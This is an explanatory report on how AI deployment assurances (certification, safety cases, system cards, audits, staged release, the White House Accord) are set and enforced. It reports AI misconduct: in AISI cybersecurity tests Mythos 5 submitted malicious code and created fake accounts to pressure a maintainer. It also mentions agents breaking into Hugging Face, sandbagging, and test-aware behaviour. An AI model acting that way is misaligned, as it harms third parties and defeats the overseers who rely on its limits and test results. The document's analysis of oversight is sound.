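# Deployment assurance standards for AI systems, and how they could be set and enforced internationally

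## What a deployment assurance is and what makes one binding

A deployment assurance is a claim that an AI system is safe, secure or fit enough to use, together with the evidence and checking that support the claim. Deployment means making a system available for use by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff. Other industries have long had such assurances. Accountants vouch for company accounts, laboratories test toys, and government inspectors examine meat. AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains do, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

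A company can sell an AI product in dozens of countries from one office, but most of the regulators and courts that might hold it to a standard have power in only one country. A proposal for an international standard therefore has to specify what a company must show before release and who could make a company abroad show it.

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A, the vendor, sells a triage assistant to hospitals in country B. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the assistant proposes how soon a doctor should see the patient. The vendor rents the underlying model from another company in A, the developer, instead of training its own. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many different tasks, and other firms also build it into their products.

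### The five parts of an assurance

The first part of the assurance is the vendor's claim that its assistant meets country A's triage standard. The second is the standard, a written criterion for judging a system, a company or a regulator. Suppose this one requires a triage product to place at least 95% of stroke patients in the most urgent group. The third is the evidence, a test on the records of 4,000 past stroke patients in which the assistant placed 97% in that group. The fourth is the conclusion an assessor reaches by comparing the evidence with the standard. The fifth is a consequence for failing, such as a hospital's right to return the product or a regulator's power to stop sales.

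Accountants work with a similar list, which CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a report from a British government advisory body, borrows for AI. Its elements are a relationship between three parties (the one responsible, the one who examines and the one who relies on the result), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The list includes no consequences. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary for professional checkers from the two main international technical standards bodies, adds a limited one by allowing whoever issued a statement of conformity to suspend or withdraw it when the product no longer meets the requirements. According to a note in the same document, such a statement gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself. Any further consequence has to come from a buyer, a court or a government, and securing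 it is most of the difficulty in making an assurance binding.

The other parts can fail too. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot tested against a standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord. Passing that test gives no confidence in the heating element. The triage standard has a similar gap if it covers only strokes in adults and the hospital also treats children with sepsis.

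### From a test to a certificate

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any measurement of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluation's result, such as the 97 in 100, becomes a verdict only when someone compares it with the standard and signs the comparison.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is a type of assurance case, which ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) describes as claims supported by argument and evidence. The vendor's top claim might be that the assistant is safe enough for adult emergency departments where a nurse reviews every proposal. Smaller claims support it: the assistant catches the urgent conditions, nurses notice when it is wrong, and an update to the model will not change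 its behaviour unnoticed. Each needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. A doctor in country B would probably start with the test records, which all came from hospitals in country A, where patients may describe their symptoms differently. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. A laboratory can verify the 97 in 100 figure, but nobody can yet verify that the assistant will do as well in country B.

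An audit is a wider examination in which an auditor gathers information about a product, process or company and determines how far it meets requirements set beforehand. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's claims and practices. Audits vary greatly in how much the auditor accepts on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

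Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, a company or a person meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or a testing laboratory is competent and impartial. Conformity assessment is the general term for all these procedures, from a company's own declaration to an outside certificate.

### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Professional checkers classify themselves by their relation to the product. In first-party checking, the vendor examines its own assistant, and its signed statement is called a declaration. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant whom the vendor hires and controls also counts as first-party. Second-party checking is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital in B that tries the assistant on its own patients before paying. ISO/IEC also put regulators who protect consumers in this category.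 A third party is independent of the vendor and has no interest as a user. Independence here means freedom from the vendor's control, so the definition allows the vendor to pay for the check.

Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, where there are penalties for selling a bad product, or where someone can remove it from the market. An AI system that could miss a stroke does not meet the first condition, because the harm could be serious. CDEI argues more generally that AI suppliers' business interests will often make first- and second-party checks too weak to justify trust.

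In the full arrangement, a laboratory tests the assistant, a certifier reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate, and an accreditor examines both the laboratory and the certifier. According to ISO, the accreditor is usually the national body of the country where the certifier issues the certificate, so the vendor's would be in country A. No higher body oversees the accreditor. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, and staff of similar bodies then assess one another's compliance. This has served trade in ordinary goods, but it is a weaker check than the word "accredited" suggests.

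Parts of the chain are also optional. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and a certifier may work without accreditation. The upper links are new for AI. When the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, the national accreditation service, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify how companies manage AI.

A certificate can also go out of date. A certifier can repeat its checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate when the product no longer meets the standard. Periodic checks suit products that rarely change, such as kettles. But Brundage and colleagues point out that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the developer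 updates its model, the vendor's certificate may within a day describe a product that no hospital is using.

### What the standard applies to

Two standards labelled "AI safety" can cover quite different things. A model standard might require the developer to show that the general-purpose model refuses to help make weapons. A product standard sets the stroke requirement. A management standard covers whether the vendor names a responsible person, records incidents and reviews updates before release. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known management standard for AI. A standard can also apply to a country's regulator, and might require that country A's authority be able to demand a company's records and halt a release. Checking countries rather than firms against such a standard is called jurisdictional certification.

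*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by the Certification Working Group, an international group of academics and industry specialists, reports that people often mistake management certificates for product certificates. A hospital that sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the vendor's website learns something about the vendor's procedures, but not how the product performs on stroke patients.

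Still, the case for relying on management certificates is a serious one. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes observe that there are not yet agreed scientific measures for properties such as dataset bias or model robustness, so a laboratory has little to test a complex model against. A well-run company can at least control where the system operates and monitor its inputs and outputs. Kuch and Kirmes call management certificates "the only trust anchor available" for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a stake in such certificates, and "only" seems too strong for the triage assistant, since anyone with the right records can count missed strokes. The claim is easier to accept for a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses.

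The layers also depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model. The company cannot arrange this alone. It may not know whom to ask, because the Certification Working Group found that the industry has not agreed on who is responsible for what when one firm's system is built on another's.

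### How a standard comes to bind

Most standards are voluntary. A standard is binding when failing to meet it has a consequence that a party cannot escape by opting out. A standard can become binding in several ways, and more than one can apply at once.

- Contract or public purchasing: a hospital, or a health ministry that buys for every hospital, makes the certificate a term of sale and refuses products without one.
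- Liability: a court that hears an injured patient's claim uses the standard as a measure of reasonable care, so a vendor that ignored it is more likely to pay damages.
- National law: a legislature turns the standard into a legal duty, and a regulator can fine the vendor or stop its sales.
- A condition of trade: country B closes its market to products that miss the standard, or to products from any country whose regulator misses it.
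- Treaty: governments promise one another to hold the companies on their territory to the standard, and each then uses its own law to keep the promise.

Each route leaves someone able to avoid being bound. A vendor can decline a contract, a government can decline to sign a treaty, and a company with no business in B can mostly ignore B's courts and regulators. Contract is the closest to a voluntary arrangement, but a buyer as large as a national health service may leave a vendor little choice. This is one reason the Certification Working Group wants governments to favour certified systems in their own purchasing. Law reaches further within a country. For example, US rules require makers of children's products to obtain independent testing, and Carnahan and Phelps report that this requirement is backed by civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. Liability is currently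 the hardest route to judge for AI, because courts have yet to settle what counts as reasonable care with a frontier model.

### The triage assistant at the border

By the time the vendor offers its assistant to a hospital in country B, it may hold a thick file.

| Document | Who signs it | What it covers | Its force in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report on the general-purpose model | The developer | The model's behaviour in general tests | None; the hospital has no contract with the developer |
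| Test report on the assistant | A laboratory in A | Results on 4,000 past stroke patients | B's regulator may accept it or order new tests |
| Safety case | The vendor | The argument for use in adult emergency departments | As much as its readers find convincing |
| Declaration of conformity | The vendor | The vendor's word that the assistant meets A's triage standard | None, unless B's law or the contract refers to it |
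| Product certificate | A certifier in A | The same claim, after an outside check | B's regulator may recognise it |
| Management certificate | A certifier in A | How the vendor runs its AI work | Helps in a tender |
| Accreditation certificate | A's national accreditation body | The competence of the certifier | B's accreditation body recognises it, if both bodies belong to the global arrangement |
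| Purchase contract | The vendor and the hospital | Price, duties and remedies | Enforceable in the courts that the contract names |

The accreditation certificate is the document most readily accepted abroad. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global ACI, has managed the arrangements under which national accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, as ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Under it, B's accreditation body trusts that A's certifier did its job competently, but this does not mean that A's triage standard satisfies B's law. The two governments can close that gap with a mutual recognition agreement for this kind of product, under which each country accepts test results or certificates issued in the other. World Trade Organization rules only encourage members to accept foreign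 results, and only where the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Without a mutual recognition agreement, B's health regulator may start the assessment again from the beginning.

Suppose the regulator approves the assistant, and a later update to the model makes it rank some stroke patients as routine. The certifier in A can withdraw its certificate, B's regulator can order its hospitals to stop using the product, and the hospital can sue the vendor under the contract. None of them can make the developer open its records or delay its next update. Country A's government might have that power, but the injured patients live in B and A's law may not cover exports. The harm and the penalties are in B, while the developer, which is in A and never dealt with the hospital, holds most of the evidence about what went wrong.

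Proposals for international AI standards are meant to repair this chain, but they differ on where. They differ on who should write the standard: the companies, a committee of technical experts, the legislature of a large market, or governments acting together. They also differ on who should check compliance, since an auditor paid by the developer, an accredited certifier, a national regulator and an international inspector would each have different access and loyalties. The hardest disagreement is over what should happen after a failure, and whether the penalty should fall on the product, the company or the country that allowed its release.

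## What assurances accompany an AI release today

A frontier AI company that releases a model in 2026 usually publishes a safety framework, a long technical report on the model, and some account of outside testing. The company writes most of this material itself. Firms with narrower products may instead hold certificates, sign declarations, buy insurance, or agree with a regulator to start with a few customers and add more later.

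### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do when a model becomes capable of causing them. It sets capability thresholds, which are abilities such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and the higher CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. Another threshold covers AI that automates AI research, which could produce more dangerous models before anyone is prepared for them.

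The promise is that if a model reaches a threshold, the matching safeguards will be in place. How much this assures depends on where the thresholds lie, and the company sets them, decides when a model has crossed one, and can change them. Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Some revision is healthy, because the first thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built yet. But when a threshold changes as models get closer to it, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the company was correcting a mistake or suiting its own convenience.

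### The claims for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The safety of the public release therefore depends on the safeguards as well as on the model, since a user who got past them would have something close to Mythos.

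The main assurance document is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. In the card for the new pair of models, Anthropic assessed catastrophic risk. It judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold or the threshold for automating AI research, and that the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, was "low". Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreeing with the judgement on CB-2, tentatively agreeing with the one on misalignment and rejecting the one on automating AI research.

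The evidence on CB-2 includes an exercise in which teams used the model on two hard research scenarios, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies a speed-up of about 7.5 times.

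Anthropic nevertheless judged the model below the threshold, and the main reason seems to be the poor quality of the results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may understate what a better-equipped group could do.

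Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that this model exceeds the threshold, but wants to know what higher number would have done so. The lack of such a number is a serious gap. In the stroke example, a reader could compare 97% with a required 95%. Here the reader gets the evidence and the conclusion, but no figure fixed in advance for judging whether one supports the other. Mowshowitz describes the marginal decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

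The disagreement over AI research is sharper. A few days before the release, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have counted the threshold as crossed. Whether he is right depends heavily on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had recently changed.

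### The argument that misalignment risk is low

The November card updates earlier assessments of misalignment, but the full argument is in the August risk report, which concentrates on Mythos 5 and a system labelled only "Model 2". The report works as a safety case, with eight claims supporting the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low. Some claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low. Others are about monitoring and other defences, and one is that Anthropic has considered the right dangers.

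Anthropic's argument depends largely on its third claim, that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the company rates a catastrophe as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so the later defences offer weak protection. Four kinds of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier Claude models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. By itself, none of the four supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

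Together, the arguments could justify "very unlikely" if they would not all fail for the same reason. But a flaw in the tests that hid misalignment in a new model would probably have hidden it in the older ones too, so the first and last arguments would fail together. Anthropic acknowledges some of this in its list of limitations, which includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes.

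Anthropic's risk rating changed during 2026. In June, its summary for Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic then corrected to "very low" to match the body of the card. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating does respond to evidence, but it is hard to use because neither phrase comes with a probability. A reader cannot tell whether the change meant twice the risk or fifty times the risk.

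Developers commonly correct these documents after publication, and some of the corrections matter. Anthropic issued an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and clarified three days later that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. Anyone relying on the first version would have thought the test was tougher than it was.

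### What outsiders saw

METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before release, under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). It used the interface that software developers use, along with some information from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. One task was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be verified, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

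These observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and METR made them on a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This arrangement may have worked well, but readers of the card see only the agreed wording.

The scope was also limited. In its summary for Opus 5.5, produced under a similar agreement, METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. An outside test of this kind adds evidence about what a model can do, but it does little to verify the company's account of its own compliance.

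The August risk report had an outside review too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they could test the reasoning but could not check the records behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access.

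Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on publicly available information and products. When developers gave assessors access to their records, they usually did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. The developers could also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### Government testers and incident reports

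Government institutes can test for dangers that private evaluators may lack the expertise or clearance to study. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose tests of Mythos 5.2 have their own section in Anthropic's card. Findings from such tests describe particular abilities or behaviours of the version tested, under the test conditions. The tests are not an approval, and AISI has no power to block a release.

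In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and that Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs.

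AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that come with public models were off, so the 9 in 43 figure doesn't estimate how often Fable misbehaves for ordinary users. But it is relevant to the claim that the underlying model respects limits when nothing forces it to, which is part of what a misalignment rating covers.

Four other incidents had come from tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic scanned its records and found the same four cases and no others as severe. It also engaged METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

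Monitoring after release offers only the modest assurance that somebody will notice and act if something goes wrong. Its visible product is incident reports, which contain only what somebody noticed, so a company with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one and look worse. Few governments have arrangements that would correct for this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

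### Certificates, declarations and insurance

Other assurances come from ordinary commerce, including the management certificates and declarations of conformity described earlier. Neither requires an outside check of how a particular model performs.

Under insurance or a warranty, the insurer or seller agrees to pay for certain losses, whether or not anyone has shown that the system is safe. The price of a policy can still be informative, since an insurer that has studied a product and offers cheap cover presumably expects few claims. For AI, it is uncertain what insurance covers. Insurers have asked regulators to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly, and public buyers to insist that frontier AI companies hold explicit cover. Until regulators decide, a hospital may be wrong to assume that its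 supplier's general policy covers a stroke that the AI system misses.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The system evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends medication without an in-person doctor's visit, KSL reports. The company, Magic Health, trades as Nolla Health and charges from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

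Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, so the company needed an exemption. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants one for twelve months. It covers only the service described in the company's proposal, and the company must follow the safety protocol in that proposal. The state expressly does not endorse the technology, and the company may not imply otherwise in its advertising. The department explains that officials want evidence from a controlled trial before they change the law permanently.

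Physicians check the system in three stages. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it takes effect, so they can stop a bad one. For the next 400, they review the decisions afterwards. The patient may already have the cream by then, but the company still learns of every mistake the reviewer spots. After that, physicians check a weekly sample to see whether the error rate is rising, and most mistakes will go unreviewed.

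Staged release is itself an assurance because each stage produces evidence for a claim about the next. Suppose the physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients. If later patients resemble these and the physicians miss nothing, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous prescriptions is below about 3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean cases, so after 500 it falls to about 0.6%. The company, which had only laboratory results and a prediction before launch, now has results from real patients in Utah and has exposed few of them to an unsupervised system. The triage vendor described earlier could get the evidence it lacks in the same way, by starting with a few hundred patients in country B while nurses and doctors checked every case.

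Staging can still miss rare failures. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance that 500 reviews contained no example. That risk may be tolerable for a skin cream, but 500 clean reviews would be a poor basis for releasing a model whose worst failure is very rare and kills thousands. A company also can't return an open-weight model to an earlier stage once anyone can download it. Besides patient counts, a staged plan needs a stopping rule, such as the number of errors that sends the company back to full review.

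Utah's earlier pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, required physicians to check more cases. They had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class is sensible, because a system can be reliable with one kind of drug and poor with another. State officials had approved this design, but 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. The state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

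The acne agreement gives the assurance some force. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output, and the company had to submit them to the state before launch. State-vetted auditors can receive de-identified patient data to validate the results. If the exemption lapses, the ordinary licensing rules apply again. These protections go well beyond what a frontier developer offers its users. They were feasible because the product does one thing, in one state, under a regulator that could have refused to allow it.

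### Who writes, who checks and what failure costs

| Assurance | Who writes the criterion | Who checks it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer, sometimes with invited reviewers | The safeguards or delay that the developer promised; a penalty only where a law makes the promise a duty |
| System card or risk report | The developer | The developer; outsiders see selected parts | A correction, a worse risk rating or public criticism |
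| Government testing | The institute, for its own tests | The institute | The developer may fix the fault; AISI cannot stop the release |
| Safety case | The developer or vendor, unless a regulator sets one | Anyone with enough access to challenge it | The argument fails, and a regulator that requires one can refuse approval |
| Management certificate | A standards body | A certifier | Suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
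| Declaration of conformity | A legislature or standards body | The vendor | A legal penalty, if the law requires the declaration |
| Insurance or warranty | The insurer or seller, in the contract | The insurer beforehand, a court in a dispute | Payment, up to the agreed limit |
| Monitoring and incident reports | The developer or a regulator | The developer's staff, users and sometimes investigators | A repair, a restriction or a new risk assessment |
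| Staged release, as in Utah | The company and the state, by agreement | Physicians, the state and auditors it has vetted | More review, or loss of the exemption |

Most of the assurance for a frontier model comes from the kinds listed in the first two rows. For both, the developer writes the criterion and does most of the checking.

### How fully companies publish, and whether they keep their word

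Several groups have compared the assurances AI companies give. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall was in things that at least one competitor already did. Almost none of the companies had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or named a capability at which they would pause development.

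Disclosure about the models themselves varies even more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rates companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed the indicators, however, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

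Neither comparison measures whether companies do what they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer by scoring 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Public evidence is a rough guide here, because a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it, and outsiders cannot tell that company from one that has done nothing.

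All three comparisons predate the 2026 documents, which are longer and in places more candid but can still omit important information. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the Mythos 5.2 card gives a figure for how often awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices (43% of audit transcripts), but little or no estimate of how much this changed its behaviour or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to know how much to discount the good results.

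## The case for company commitments checked by outside auditors

Frontier developers could keep writing their own safety commitments and have private auditors check them. The auditors would read a company's confidential records, test its models and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed version of this proposal in January 2026. By the end of the year, six large AI companies had promised the US president that they would hire auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company.

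### Why companies and private auditors

AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge because they have the training records, the unreleased versions of their models and the staff who understand both. They cannot publish everything, because some of the material would help competitors or people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for granting access to outsiders, who can study the confidential material and share their reasoning with everyone else.

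Outsiders who see only the finished product can miss the most dangerous period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. The paper also cites the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version, as outsiders usually do, could not have caught it. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

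Private arrangements can also change quickly. Anthropic revised two of its capability thresholds in 2026. A company and its auditor can rewrite a test in days, while a legislature or standards committee may need years. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff and adapting quickly enough.

The last argument is that auditors can work across borders without a treaty, because their right to enter comes from a contract. In the triage example, nobody in country B could make the developer in country A open its records, but an auditor invited by the developer could read them and publish a conclusion for hospitals in B and everywhere else. Accountants do much the same for foreign investors, though company law usually requires their audits. Brundage and colleagues note, however, that export controls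 may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so B's hospitals might have to trust an auditor from A.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of protection. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and must make sure the problems they find get fixed.

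The board committee is a sensible addition because managers who are about to launch a model have a reason to play down an auditor's bad news, and the board can overrule them.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board review is less firm, as the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

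Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the audits themselves. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who starts work in the summer. Oddly, the auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards. Because those standards are internal to each company, Google's auditor and Meta's might check against quite different lists. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work on shared standards, which may eventually solve this problem.

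Companies also face no formal consequence for missing the dates, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and that the vice president praised cooperation with the companies over regulation.

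The dates still have some use. In January, journalists and customers can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad. The Accord also mentions that governments might one day write its measures into law. If they do, the companies will already have the staff and contracts the law would require.

### Seoul in 2024 and Dumfries House in 2026

The best-known earlier promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was stronger than anything in the Accord, which concerns procedures and sets no limit on risk. The signatories were also more varied, with companies from China, South Korea, France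 and the United Arab Emirates, while all six in the Accord are American. But the Seoul text left outside evaluation largely to each company's judgement. Following through also proved much harder than signing, since Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave low scores to the frameworks that grew out of these commitments.

The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. King Charles III brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September 2026, and Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the result on 4 December. The foundation names contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the ten principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design"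 and for humans always to stay in control. The principles have no signatories to hold to account, and an auditor would have trouble deciding whether a company had complied. The Accord is quite precise by comparison, since whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can mean three weeks of tests or years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in what auditors may see and what they have to assume.

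AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one system and usually takes a few weeks. The auditors query several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They also receive some unpublished information, but they largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They might conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers could infer little from this about the company's other models, and nothing about anything the company hid. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call such work an audit. METR's ten-day test of Opus 5.5 seems to belong roughly at this level.

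An audit at AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months. The auditors see some of the model's inner workings, samples of the training logs, records of past incidents and the full safety case. They interview staff in several departments and repeat some of the company's tests. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. They could conclude that the company's results are valid and that it followed its own release procedure. They still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Such an audit should catch a careless company, or one that published only its most flattering results, but it could miss a secret training run.

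At AAL-3, or high assurance, the auditors stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision. They have full access to every model and continuous access to internal messages about safety. They also track how the company uses its computing power, which should expose any large training run it failed to declare. They might conclude that no undeclared run above an agreed size took place. That conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone other than the company has to fund the audit. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect a very sceptical reader to refuse to rely on the audit when the stakes are extremely high.

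At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that a well-funded opponent is trying to cheat them. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then rule out a breach of an agreed restriction, even one the company had tried to hide, unless it relied on a trick that nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify cooperation on basic safety standards.

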